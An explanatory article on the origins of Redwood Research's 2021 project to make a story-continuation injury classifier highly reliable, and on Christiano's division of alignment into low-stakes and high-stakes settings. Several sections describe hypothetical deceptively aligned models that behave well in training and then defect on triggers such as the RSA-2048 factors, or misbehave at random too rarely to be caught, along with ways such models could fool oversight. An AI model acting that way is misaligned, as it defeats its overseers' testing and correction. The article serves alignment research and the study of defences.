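# Why Redwood Research began with an injury classifier: the origins and motivation of its 2021 project on high-stakes reliability

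## What Redwood set out to build in 2021, and how it chose the project

Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend, including systems much more capable than people. In its first empirical project, which began in August 2021, Redwood tried to make a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next, never continue a short piece of fiction with someone getting injured. The injuries stood in for a worse act, one that a powerful future AI system must not commit even once. Redwood wanted to know whether training could make failures so rare that nobody could cause one, even by trying hard.

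*The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, 2026) traces Redwood to an earlier project, which Buck Shlegeris and several others dropped in mid-2021 to take up empirical alignment research. They chose the injury task first, and everyone at Redwood, about six people, started work on it at the beginning of August. Shlegeris, then chief technology officer, described the plan in *Redwood Research's current project*, which the EA Forum's entry on Redwood dates to 21 September 2021. On 5 October Redwood, which by then had ten staff, opened a public question session, *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (2021). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center, published his own case for the project on 12 November in *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*.

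Christiano had proposed the project and gave advice while it ran. He also sat on Redwood's three-person board with its chief executive, Nate Thomas, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became Redwood's largest funder. At the top of his post, Christiano disclosed that he had proposed the project and sat on the board, and warned that this might bias him, especially towards thinking this was a good problem to work on. His post is good evidence of the project's purpose because he proposed it, but his possible bias makes the post weaker evidence that the project was a good idea.

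### The task

The system has two parts. The generator, a language model trained on fan fiction, writes a continuation of a story prompt. The classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, takes the prompt and the continuation and estimates the probability that the continuation describes someone getting injured. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the paper that came out of the project, used three-sentence prompts and one-sentence continuations.

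The generator receives a prompt and writes a continuation. It picks words at random from weighted possibilities, so a second attempt at the same prompt usually gives a different sentence. If the classifier's estimate of injury is above a fixed threshold, the system discards the continuation and the generator writes another. The system outputs the first continuation that scores below the threshold. The generator and classifier together are called the filtered generator.

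In September 2021 the generator was either OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 or a smaller open model, GPT-Neo, which Redwood had fine-tuned (trained further) on fan fiction. The team had picked the stories in alphabetical order of file path, so almost all of them were about the teenage spy Alex Rider. This is why Astral Codex Ten titled its lay account of the project *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* The classifier was another language model, DeBERTa, fine-tuned on continuations that paid contractors had labelled. A public demonstration set the threshold at a 10% estimated chance of injury, though Shlegeris cautioned that the scores were badly calibrated and the real chance at that setting was much lower.

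A classifier of this sort can go wrong in two ways. A false negative is an injurious continuation that it passes as safe. In one case from 20 September, a narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the classifier accepted the continuation "It had the effect that you'd expect." A false positive is a harmless continuation that it rejects. Redwood cared far more about false negatives, and a little arithmetic shows why the loop permits this. Suppose the generator continues some prompt injuriously with probability *p*, and the classifier has a false negative rate *f* and a false positive rate *q* on that prompt. The share of accepted continuations that contain an injury is then

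*pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

In a hypothetical fight scene, half of the possible continuations contain an injury (*p* = 0.5). The classifier misses one in 1,000 of these (*f* = 0.001) and rejects a quarter of the harmless ones (*q* = 0.25). About one accepted continuation in 750 then contains an injury, and the system needs 2.7 draws on average to find one it accepts. Cutting *f* tenfold would cut the failures about tenfold, while removing every false positive would save less than one draw. The classifier can therefore be overcautious, provided that the harmless continuations it rejects are no better than the ones it keeps.

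Deciding what counted as an injury required human judgement. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count, but the labellers had to ask about vampires and about the Terminator, who is a cyborg. Redwood also made an exception for continuations too obscure for the generator itself to interpret correctly. If the generator continued the story as though nobody had been hurt, Shlegeris did not consider the classifier's miss an egregious failure. He was unsure whether this was the right rule or how to state it exactly.

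In an interview, the project's lead pointed out that a classifier could achieve safety simply by calling everything unsafe (Filan 2022, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*). Redwood therefore added a condition on quality. Human judges would compare two continuations of the same prompt, one from the filtered generator and one from the unfiltered generator, and choose the one that was more coherent and better suited to the story. The filtered text had to win at least about half the time, since a 50% win rate would mean that filtering had not reduced quality.

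That condition is easy to meet on most prompts. By Shlegeris's figures, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen fan-fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury. On the rest, the filter has almost nothing to remove, so the filtered text will tie with the unfiltered text almost automatically. Testing only on passages where the original story continues with an injury would be much harder, and in September Shlegeris had not decided which kind of test to use. Ziegler and colleagues later used the condition to set the threshold, choosing the strictest setting at which the filtered text's win rate, allowing for statistical error, stays above 48%.

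Building the filtered generator was the first of two planned steps. A filtered generator is slow because it may have to write and score many continuations to deliver one, and a developer in a hurry might prefer to do without it. In the second step, Redwood meant to train a single generator to behave like the filtered pair, probably by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The classifier would supply the score. Shlegeris expected progress on this step to be much easier to measure, because checking an output with a classifier costs far less than asking a person. The 2022 paper covers only the first step. Ziegler told Filan that the team did not change the generator and only filtered its output.

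Redwood first aimed to build a classifier good enough that nobody could find a prompt on which the filtered generator had a noticeable chance of producing an injury. Testing on typical stories can't show whether a classifier meets that standard, because its remaining mistakes are too rare to turn up, so someone has to look for them. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails badly, training it on them, and searching again. Redwood hired people at $30 an hour to trick the classifier. By 20 September, though, most of the work had been ordinary training on labelled examples. Redwood had made only first attempts at cleverer searches, such as looking for prompts after which the classifier would score "and then he stabbed the guy in the face" as non-violent.

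Shlegeris kept running into a problem with such searches. Any trick that picks out the classifier's likely mistakes could also serve as an extra check when the classifier is in use, so the mistakes it finds are not really the hard ones. One exception was to label continuations that had only just passed. If the system accepts continuations when the classifier is at least 99% sure they are safe, and its scores are accurate, then a continuation rated 99.1% safe is nine times as likely to be unsafe as one rated 99.9% safe.

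Nobody had set how close to "never" the team had to come. Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99.99% success, or one failure in 10,000, is four nines. Shlegeris wanted enough nines that reaching the target would require something new. Christiano suggested thinking of ten to thirty nines, where ten means one failure in ten billion.

### Why this project

Redwood Research set out its general criteria in the October question session. It would do applied research, which meant finding out how to make other people's ideas for aligning AI work. It would work on current models, since contact with concrete problems seemed healthy, but would choose those problems with superhuman systems in mind and ask whether each family of techniques was "a dead end". It also wanted to do valuable work that would not have happened elsewhere. Redwood did not plan to do much theory itself. It meant to collect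 project ideas from theoretically minded researchers across the field and supply the engineers and management to carry them out, which is how its whole staff came to work on a proposal from Christiano.

The project reflected Redwood Research's view of where alignment might fail. In the same weeks, Shlegeris was writing about the theory-practice gap, the difference between how well an alignment method could perform if every part worked as hoped and how well engineers could get it to perform. Human feedback, for instance, is simple in theory, but in practice somebody has to recruit labellers and check their work. Redwood estimated that perhaps 30% of the risk of an AI accident came from cases where researchers had more or less solved the alignment problem in time but the leading companies did not use the solution. In its simple model, a company would adopt a method when the pressure to do so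 exceeded the inconvenience. Applied research could reduce the inconvenience by solving practical problems in advance and giving people experience with the method.

When asked which gap the injury project addressed, Redwood named the whole family of methods that try to improve a model's worst behaviour by training it on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Christiano valued such methods chiefly as a defence against deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well because it is in training, and would behave badly once it could do so without risk to itself. It passes ordinary tests, so its developers learn little from them. They might learn more by running it on many simulated situations that look like real opportunities to do harm, and Christiano considered this one of the main concrete candidates for dealing with the problem.

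The project met some of Redwood's criteria better than others. It was certainly applied, and it used current models. On whether the work might be a dead end, Redwood said that people thinking up tricks by hand would not be enough to guarantee good behaviour from a superhuman model, but that skill at the manual version was plausibly a prerequisite for research on versions that might be enough. This part of the case therefore depends on an uncertain claim. The project least fits the criterion that the work would not otherwise happen. Adversarial training was already a standard technique, as Ziegler readily agreed when Filan raised the point, though academic researchers seldom attempted such high reliability against so open-ended a kind of failure. Asked for an example of the odd, theory-driven work it hoped to do, Redwood proposed trying out imitative generalization, a complicated scheme for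 getting a model to answer questions that people cannot check, which industry laboratories might never take the trouble to build.

Redwood had other proposals, including *Automating Auditing* (2021), which Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in the same field, originally wrote as a research proposal for Redwood. He proposed a game in which one researcher secretly damages a language model and another, who can inspect the model's internal workings but not its training data, has to say what is wrong with it. Later, a second language model would learn to do the inspecting. Hubinger shared Redwood's concern about deceptive models but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about method. He held that good behaviour in every situation researchers can check will never be a meaningful guarantee, so they must learn to read the algorithm inside the model.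 If he was right, even the most thorough search for bad inputs leaves the central danger in place. Shlegeris commented on Hubinger's draft, but his September announcement does not compare the two plans. He claimed only that the project Redwood chose was probably about as valuable, per unit of effort, as some of the best applied alignment projects then under way.

Shlegeris also mentions "more mundane reasons" for the choice, including that the task had nice properties as a first public project with large language models, but does not list those properties. Two likely ones are that untrained people could recognise failures and that fairly small models could perform the task, both of which Ziegler and colleagues wanted. Redwood also thought its staff had the right experience, because the project needed much the same skills as one Christiano had led at OpenAI, and Ziegler had come from OpenAI's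 alignment team.

That earlier project was *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 2020 paper that collected people's preferences between pairs of summaries, trained a model to predict those preferences, and used the model's scores to train a better summariser. Redwood's project followed the same two steps, with judgements about injury in place of preferences, but its standard for success was stricter. A summariser that writes one dreadful summary in a thousand still does well on average, whereas a story generator that produces an injury once in a thousand tries has failed at Redwood's task. Shlegeris therefore described the project as the summarisation work redone for worst-case performance, which is how badly a system can fail on any input it might receive. The summarisation team had worked out the basics of learning from preferences so that others could try more advanced methods,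 and had never claimed that learning from preferences would solve alignment. Redwood hoped to do the same for adversarial training.

Some support came from outside this circle. MIRI's *October 2021 Newsletter* (2021) encouraged MIRI's supporters to apply for jobs at Redwood, and in it Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior MIRI researcher who was hard to please, called the problem interesting. He thought the choice of injury was irrelevant, since a filter against characters speaking aloud would pose basically the same problem. He liked the experiment because he could not predict how it would come out, so his support did not depend on the filter being useful. MIRI reported that he expected the basic task to succeed but wanted to know whether people could always fool the classifier again after retraining, and how much harmless text it would have to exclude to catch every injury.

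### From "worst-case" to "high-stakes"

The project is now best known under the phrase "high-stakes reliability", but when Shlegeris announced it in September 2021, he wrote of worst-case performance and worst-case guarantees and never mentioned high stakes. Redwood referred to worst-case performance again in October. In May 2022 it published a report called *High-stakes alignment via adversarial training*, and Ziegler and colleagues put "high-stakes reliability" in the title of their paper. "Worst-case" describes a way of judging a system, even a story filter on which little depends, while "high-stakes" describes a situation in which a single mistake may be beyond repair. When Ziegler explained the project to Filan in August 2022, he took the idea of high stakes from Christiano, who had split the alignment problem in two according to whether any single decision could do that much damage.

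## Low stakes and high stakes: Christiano's division of the alignment problem

In February 2018, three and a half years before the injury project began, Christiano published a post called *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*. He thought that if aligning AI built by existing methods proved impossible, one of the most likely reasons would be the difficulty of optimizing worst-case performance, combined with some bad luck in how the technology turned out.

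Training usually gives a model good average-case performance on inputs like its training examples. Christiano saw that the model may still fail on new kinds of input, or fail on familiar inputs so rarely that nobody sees it happen. Developers can often tolerate such failures because they can correct the model afterwards, but correction comes too late if the first failure does irreversible damage.

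Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, worked out how little ordinary testing helps with the rare failures. Suppose a model has the same unknown chance of misbehaving at every step, in training and in use, and that at the outset every value of this chance is equally plausible. If the model gets through *m* training steps without misbehaving, the probability that it misbehaves at least once in the next *n* steps is

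*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

A model that has completed a million clean training steps therefore has about a 50% chance of failing at least once in its first million uses. Cutting that probability to one in 1,000 would take about a billion clean steps. Hubinger called the starting assumption conservative, since random misbehaviour may well be rarer than it implies. But the assumption that training and use look alike is optimistic, and it does not hold for a model that actively searches for differences between them.

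Christiano distinguished between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, a system handles a novel situation badly, whereas in a malign failure it continues to act competently but towards a goal nobody intended. A system that fails benignly may behave erratically or serve an attacker's purposes. In a dangerous enough situation this could be disastrous, as human incompetence could. But its errors do not systematically work against people, and Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to prevent them all. He focused on malign failures, which he thought were less likely and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case.

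The distinction is sometimes unclear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches for the plan that best fits the prediction. A slight error in the prediction looks benign, but it directs a capable search toward the wrong goal. Christiano hoped to make the distinction clearer by training systems to stay open to human correction instead of acting on their best guess at human values, but he called this hope highly speculative.

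His methods also needed an overseer that could recognise a malign failure from an input and the model's output. He wanted this overseer to be significantly smarter than the model, and hoped to build one by amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of many calls to an AI model. He suspected that other researchers were pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined people overseeing models much smarter than themselves. Given a strong overseer, the concrete goal is to find a model that never produces an output the overseer would judge catastrophic.

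### Adversaries, proofs and transparency

Adversarial training is the most direct way to pursue that goal. But the adversary, the person or program searching for bad inputs, will probably miss some. Christiano imagined one that needs 2^*N* seconds to find the *N*th failure. Doubling the search time then finds only one more failure, and the thirtieth takes 34 years. The world is far more complex than any training procedure and will produce failures the adversary never found. He suggested making the adversary's job easier, for example by giving it tools to see inside the model or letting it alter some of the model's internal computation.

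Verification means trying to prove that no bad input exists. Such proofs are extremely hard for large models, and they also require a formal statement of what the model must not do, which nobody can write for "catastrophe". Christiano's suggestions included training a slow, careful model of the overseer and using it as that statement.

Transparency means understanding the computation inside the model. Christiano argued that this might work better against malign failures than benign ones. A malign failure takes intelligence, and training makes a model intelligent only in the parts that do something during training. The computation behind a malign failure must therefore run on the training data, where researchers can look for it. Training against what they find is dangerous because it may remove the failures they can understand and leave the others. Christiano advised developers who felt at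 all unsure of their methods to treat the discovery of one malign failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

In his *Alignment Newsletter #43*, Rohin Shah (2019) doubted that any of this would yield a guarantee. An adversary would have to find every way a system could fail, because the system could still fail in any way the adversary missed. Shah allowed that an adversary with enough extra information might manage this, but it seemed very hard "to knowably meet this standard". He added that verification usually assumes fast and unlimited access to the formal statement, whereas consulting an overseer takes a lot of resources. He expected transparency to add some safety without proving anything.

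Christiano answered the last two points in the comments on his post. He wrote that if an overseer takes somewhat more compute to run than the model, verification should also take only somewhat more compute. Shah replied that a worst-case guarantee might require consulting the overseer far more often than training does. Christiano was unsure, since checking for catastrophe might add little compute if avoiding catastrophe is easy and the model's main task takes nearly all its capacity. Shah agreed that the extra compute was not clearly an obstacle. Shah had also thought the argument for transparency assumed that models cannot generalise beyond their training data, but he withdrew this reading when Christiano explained the point about training and intelligence.

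Christiano did not reply there to the objection about adversaries, and he had already conceded much of it in his post. This objection bears most on Redwood because its injury project used adversarial training. If contractors search for a month and find no failures, they have shown that failures are hard to find with their methods, but someone still has to argue that those methods would have found any failure that matters.

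### The low-stakes setting

Christiano set out his division of the problem in *Low-stakes Alignment*, an April 2021 post. Researchers already roughly divided the problem into outer alignment, which meant finding a good objective to train a model on, and inner alignment, which meant making sure the trained model robustly pursues that objective. Christiano was working on good objectives but found these terms too vague to define a research problem, so he instead defined his problem by a condition on the situation, that the stakes are low.

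Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A situation is therefore not low-stakes if the AI can quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training.

In such a situation, developers do not have to anticipate every strange input. When the inputs change, the model does badly for a while, and its developers retrain it on the cases it encountered. Its mistakes in the meantime do little harm because no single decision matters much. The main remaining problem is the objective, since retraining only helps if the developers can tell good decisions from bad ones.

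Christiano made this precise with three quantities. The AI makes *T* decisions in all. No single decision can cost more than ρ (the Greek letter rho), measured by comparing the best and worst outputs the AI could give at that step if all its later decisions were aligned ones. The delay *k* is the number of decisions between collecting a piece of data and deploying a model trained on it. The AI meets the low-stakes goal if the total value it achieves falls short of an aligned model's by no more than

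O(ρ*k*√*T*),

where the O means "up to a constant factor".

The argument that a perfect objective would achieve this begins by breaking the total shortfall into single decisions. Write *U*ₜ(*y*) for the expected value if the AI outputs *y* at step *t* and behaves perfectly afterwards. Let *y*ₜ be its actual output and *a*ₜ the output an aligned model would have given. Once the AI has produced *y*ₜ, perfect behaviour from then on begins with *a*ₜ₊₁, so *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ) equals *U*ₜ₊₁(*a*ₜ₊₁). Adding up the losses step by step, the intermediate values cancel, and the total shortfall is just the sum of

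*U*ₜ(*a*ₜ) − *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ)

over all the steps. Each term is the cost of one decision that the AI really faced, and none exceeds ρ. Developers with a perfect objective could score those decisions and train on them.

The square root comes from online learning, the theory of systems that keep learning while they are in use. Its usual measure is regret, the accumulated shortfall against some better model. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts a model slightly after each batch of examples. If the error is convex (shaped like a bowl, so every downhill path leads to the bottom), regret grows only in proportion to √*T*.

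If ρ = 1 and *k* = 10, and we ignore the constant, then after 10,000 decisions √*T* is 100 and the AI has lost at most 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it has lost at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The total keeps rising, but the average loss shrinks as the system stays in use. Faster retraining also reduces the loss. With *k* = 1, the AI would lose at most 1,000 over the million decisions.

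The bound is not proved for neural networks, because their errors are not convex, but Christiano argued for it heuristically. If gradient descent fails to find the best network, he reasoned, the failure hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He also argued that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. The experiments he knew of fitted this picture, he said, and he would revise his view if others did not. One commenter thought he had chosen the wrong comparison, because somebody deciding whether to deploy an AI cares how it compares with whatever they would use otherwise, perhaps human judgement, which might be better than anything the training can find.

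Assuming a perfect objective is a larger idealisation. Whether a decision was right may depend on facts that nobody learns for years, and Christiano thought he would settle for a model that does as well in expectation as an aligned one. Another commenter observed that the low-stakes assumption shifts some of the difficulty to the training signal. The model no longer has to generalise safely to new situations, because it can learn them gradually, but the training signal still has to be right in each of them.

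A low-stakes world could still go badly wrong. Christiano described one full of safeguards, where any big change takes thousands of small steps spread over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, things could get worse one small step at a time without anyone recognising any step as the mistake.

Shah liked the new definition because it rests on an assumption about the AI's environment, whereas the obvious alternative, assuming that the AI is really trying to pursue the true objective, is an assumption about the thing researchers are supposed to build. Christiano agreed that this was probably its main appeal. Researchers who assume a well-meaning AI can build part of the solution into that assumption, which is harder to do when the assumption is about how much damage one decision can do.

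### What the bound leaves out

The bound on losses while learning from mistakes guarantees nothing if a single decision can destroy everything at stake. In that case, ρ equals the total value at stake, *V*. With *k* = 10 and 10,000 decisions, the bound allows a loss of 1,000*V*, although only *V* can be lost. Retraining after every decision would lower the bound to 100*V*, which is still more than the total.

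Hubinger had noticed this in 2019 while considering continual retraining as a remedy for random misbehaviour. He wrote that retraining does not remove the problem, because developers will presumably still deploy the system where some of its actions cannot be undone. Retraining may help by raising the number of bad actions needed before the situation becomes unrecoverable, which amounts to lowering the stakes.

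Christiano called the rest of the problem "handling catastrophes". In 2021 he admitted that researchers did not quite know how to formulate it, which was one of his reasons for working on low stakes first. He also expected progress on low stakes to help with catastrophes, because a method for finding good objectives would probably resemble a method for telling an adversary what to look for.

Christiano had earlier tried to formulate the problem in *Learning with catastrophes*, which Shah summarised in the same newsletter. An oracle labels any sequence of observations and actions as catastrophic or not, and the task is to train an agent that never produces a catastrophic sequence. This would be easy with unlimited computing power, because researchers could search every possible environment, correct the agent wherever it failed, and repeat. Shah pointed out that even this ideal version needs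 a restriction, because if the oracle judges only outcomes, some conceivable environment will produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does. Researchers must therefore either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge the agent's actions as well as the outcomes, perhaps based on whether anyone could have known that those actions would cause something bad.

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues gave a practical definition of a high-stakes reliability setting. It has a measure of average performance on the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in deployment. During training, an overseer can safely detect a catastrophe in any new example, but it may not be feasible to consult the overseer every time the system is used. People might examine tens of thousands of outputs during training but not hundreds of millions afterwards, so the model must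 learn to avoid catastrophes before it is deployed. The definition fits the story task, where an injury counts as the catastrophe and people can usually recognise one, but it leaves open how to recognise a catastrophe that a clever system has disguised.

### How Redwood used the division

In its May 2022 report, Redwood Research described two ways to simplify the alignment problem. The first assumes that no single decision by the AI can be catastrophic, though its decisions may be hard to judge. The second allows for catastrophic decisions but assumes that people can judge any particular action well, though perhaps too slowly or expensively to do it continuously. Redwood placed the injury project in this second setting, where stakes are high and oversight is easy. It thought each setting probably contained a substantial part of the alignment problem's difficulty. Its working assumption was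 that researchers could greatly reduce the overall risk by combining techniques that greatly reduced the risk in each setting.

Research on low stakes could produce an overseer able to judge difficult actions, and research on high stakes could use that overseer to search for catastrophes in advance. But the overseer must be more reliable in this search than in the low-stakes setting, where an occasional misjudgment does little harm. If it misjudges the one case in which an adversary has exposed a malign model, that model goes into use.

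Another researcher had raised a similar worry with Christiano about his earlier proposals. An overseer that performs well on average might still miss an obscure fault in the particular model it has to approve. Christiano answered that about half of the overseer's work would be checking the current model, which it would do repeatedly, so it could not perform well on average if it was bad at this. Developers could also freeze a promising model and check it for much longer. Christiano accepted that his reply depended on someone being able to train a model to do the checking, but he thought alignment was lost anyway if nobody could.

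Deceptive alignment can arise from problems in either setting. Ziegler told Filan that he saw it mainly as a high-stakes problem, because even a perfect training signal could produce a model that behaves flawlessly in training and fails later. He added that poor oversight could also produce a deceptive model, one that had learned to fool its developers' checks. Filan asked whether, by construction, everything would be fine once researchers had solved both problems. "I think that's the hope," Ziegler said, at least as far as alignment went. Redwood did not offer an argument that the combination would work, and the injury project could not test it because it assumed that oversight was easy.

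### Relaxed adversarial training

Even with a perfect overseer, ordinary adversarial training can catch a failure only if the adversary produces an actual input that causes it. A deceptive model could choose a trigger that nobody can produce in advance. Hubinger gives an example of Christiano's based on RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors nobody had found. A model could behave well until it sees the factors. The adversary cannot write that input without factoring the number, but the factors might well appear one day while the model is in use. Redwood Research gave a similar example, a model that misbehaves when it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain long enough to suggest that the year is 2030.

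As a remedy, Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary may submit a pseudo-input, which describes a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation, and training penalises the model if it would. Honest mistakes and failures to do anything interesting count as acceptable, so the method focuses on something close to what Christiano calls malign failures.

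The descriptions need limits. Christiano wanted it to be easy for an adversary to find a description under which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists. He also wanted it to be easy enough for a good model never to behave unacceptably under any permitted description. "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" fails the second condition, because every model behaves unacceptably on such inputs by definition. Hubinger proposed replacing the hard limit with probabilities. The overseer would estimate how likely the situation is to arise in use and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does, then multiply the two. Suppose, for illustration, that one input in ten million will contain the factors and that the model would misbehave on half of those. The penalty then reflects a risk of one in 20 million per input, which the overseer can estimate without factoring anything.

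The hard part is the overseer's second estimate, because nobody can run the model on the input in question. The overseer has to work out from the model's internals what it would do. Hubinger concluded that the scheme should mostly succeed if training can make models transparent enough without making them much worse or much harder to find, and that otherwise it has little chance. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later proposed a related approach, in which developers would estimate the frequency of catastrophe and train a model until the estimate is acceptably small. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives one reason for wanting such a method, which is that a sufficiently advanced deceptive system might keep up its pretence even through extensive adversarial training.

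Redwood Research thought that adversarial training with actual inputs would reduce the chance of an AI takeover but was unsure by how much. It said that this version might deal with inner alignment only if researchers were somewhat lucky about how gradient descent works or how developers build the technology. Redwood was more hopeful about the relaxed version, which it thought might remove many of the more plausible threats that remained, and it expected the injury project to help develop it. Researchers could plausibly learn from the project how to organise a search and how a model changes when they train it on what they find, but much less about reading a model's internals, on which Hubinger's version depends. In September 2022, Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had moved to simpler tasks, partly to learn whether any simple form of relaxed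 adversarial training works.

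## Why a story filter was thought to resemble preventing a catastrophe

Christiano's division of the alignment problem describes the kind of problem Redwood wanted to study. To explain why anybody should expect to learn about that problem from fan fiction, Redwood relied on an analogy. Shlegeris set it out in Redwood's September 2021 announcement, and Christiano developed it that November.

Shlegeris imagined a very powerful future system and something its developers never want it to do, such as "kill everyone" or "deceive your creators". He supposed that the developers can check whether the system would do this on a given input. A person might consider whether the output is obviously terrible, or a group might deliberate with a great deal of help from AI. Either check would be too slow to run on everything the system does, so the developers train a fast classifier to imitate the check, erring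 on the side of caution. Finally, they train a single model that has "internalized" the classifier's standard and can work without a filter.

In the story task, the forbidden behaviour is describing an injury. The slow check is a contractor reading the continuation, and the injury classifier is a fast imitation of that check. The single generator that Redwood planned to train in its second step corresponds to the model that has learned the standard itself.

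Filan asked Ziegler why Redwood used people as judges when a program would have made its experiments faster. Ziegler replied that researchers with an automatic check might be tempted to run it an enormous number of times and come to depend on methods that need that many checks. Nobody can write a program that recognises every catastrophe, so such methods might be useless for the real problem. He thought a test task could resemble the future problem in many respects and researchers had to choose which ones to keep. Redwood chose to keep the vague standard and the expensive human judges.

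Shlegeris expected the "grown-up version" of the problem to involve difficulties absent from the story task, and to need techniques that the models of 2021 were not smart enough to support. He gave three reasons for working on the easy version anyway. First, Redwood's techniques might be early steps towards the ones researchers eventually use. Second, they might provide baselines, simple methods to compare with more elaborate ones. Third, he wanted people to be able to enforce worst-case guarantees on the most powerful AI systems at every point between then and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. That would require starting by solving the problem for the systems of the time.

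In the October question session, Redwood Research described a similar idea as "fire drills for AI safety". Every year, applied researchers would try the best known alignment techniques on the most capable systems and fix the problems they found, so that a company about to build AGI could hire people who had already done this work. This reason depends less on the analogy than the other two do, since a guarantee for the best current systems would be useful in itself. But someone would have to obtain that guarantee on a leading system. GPT-3 was a leading system in September 2021, but Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-Neo in the 2022 paper, a far smaller model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

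### A model that waits for its chance

Christiano saw two big sources of alignment risk. One was that an AI might be so capable that people could not tell it had done something terrible until it was too late, for example because they had already carried out its plan. The other was the treacherous turn, when a deceptively aligned model stops behaving well because it is in use or too smart for people to correct. He spent most of his time on the first, but he valued Redwood's project because it bore on the second.

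A model that waits for an opportunity has to act when it thinks the opportunity has come, so Christiano wanted to test it on simulated opportunities. If the model tries something terrible in a simulation, it harms nobody, and the developers can adjust it and carry on. He added that training on these discoveries might teach the model only to avoid the particular situations in the test, so developers might prefer to respond in some other way, though they would still want to know about the attempt. They also have to be able to recognise the attempt, which assumes that they have dealt with undetectable harm. Christiano thought this kind of search would be especially important if developers were "just 'winging it'" without a principled approach to alignment.

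He compared searching for inputs on which a classifier misses an obvious injury to searching for inputs on which an AI deliberately kills everyone. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect but thought it surprisingly good. In both cases the model's task is extremely easy, so a model should be able to do it without learning much more about the world. But ordinary training leaves rare failures, because a model that gets almost every example right has few errors left to learn from.

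Christiano also thought false positives were tolerable in both problems. Most inputs are obviously safe, so a cautious system loses little by behaving awkwardly on the riskiest ones. He was content for it to reject many unfamiliar inputs until its developers could retrain it.

This tolerance may not extend far beyond fiction. Filan pointed out that a story has many continuations of about the same quality, whereas a player of the board game Go has to choose from a narrow range of moves to win. Ziegler agreed that this freedom had made it easier to maintain quality. He guessed that such a conservative filter would significantly reduce performance on more constrained tasks. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the prompt concerns a plane and a nuclear bomb. The only continuation shown that passed the filter was an author's note announcing a first attempt at fan fiction. A story can safely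 continue by abandoning the scene, but a system with a specific task to finish may have no equivalent option.

Christiano also hoped that the leading laboratories would eventually have large "adversarial evaluation departments", which would try extremely hard to find any situation in which a model deliberately causes harm, undermines safety measures or hides its abilities. These departments could invent implausible situations and remove the safeguards that would normally stop the model. Other people would test the departments' methods on artificial cases to see what they missed. Christiano thought teams of 20 or more people at leading laboratories were realistic within ten years, and that they would do much better if they grew out of groups with years of practice in such work.

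He did not expect this to be enough, because a deceptive model much smarter than the department and its AI helpers could cause trouble too subtle for them to notice. Still, this part of his case could hold even if the story filter failed, because he counted experienced people and tested methods among the project's results. The same argument also supports any other project that would give people the same practice, so it is a weak reason to prefer this one.

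### Ten to thirty nines

Christiano wanted enough nines of reliability that a model would probably never fail catastrophically, even if people ran it on many times more inputs than it had seen in training and the inputs changed in an unlucky way. A system that produces 300 million outputs with four nines of reliability fails about 30,000 times. With ten nines, the chance of even one failure is about 3%, which is still far too high if one failure could kill everyone. A change in the inputs could also raise the failure rate, so it makes sense to aim well beyond ten nines.

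Nobody could confirm such reliability by checking random outputs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that *n* random outputs contain no failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* outputs without a single failure. Four nines of reliability would take 30,000 labels, which Redwood later priced at about $10,000. Ten nines would take 3 × 10¹⁰ labels and cost about $10 billion. For thirty nines, a tester who had labelled a trillion outputs every second since the Big Bang would have only about a seventh of the labels needed.

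Human error makes this even harder. In the test set for the 2022 paper, two labellers disagreed about 391 of roughly 100,000 story snippets. At that rate, 30 billion labels would leave more than 100 million disagreements to settle before anyone could conclude that the classifier had made no mistakes.

The alternative is to look for failures deliberately. Ziegler and colleagues proposed measuring how often the system fails on inputs that people have designed to break it, and how hard it is to find a new failure. These measurements are practical, but nobody can convert them into nines of reliability. If an attacker takes an hour to write an input that causes a failure, researchers learn that such inputs exist, but not how often they will occur in actual use.

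Ziegler told Filan that both random testing and deliberate search have a loose counterpart in what a deceptive model might do. Such a model could wait for a striking change that shows it is no longer in training, and an adversary tries to produce such changes. If the model cannot tell training from use, it could instead misbehave at random and very rarely. If it did so once in 100 million runs, it would have about a 1% chance of misbehaving during a million training runs, but it would misbehave about ten times over a billion runs in use. Searching for a special input would not expose this model, because no special input triggers it. Christiano's evaluation departments would search over random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's chance choices, as well as over inputs.

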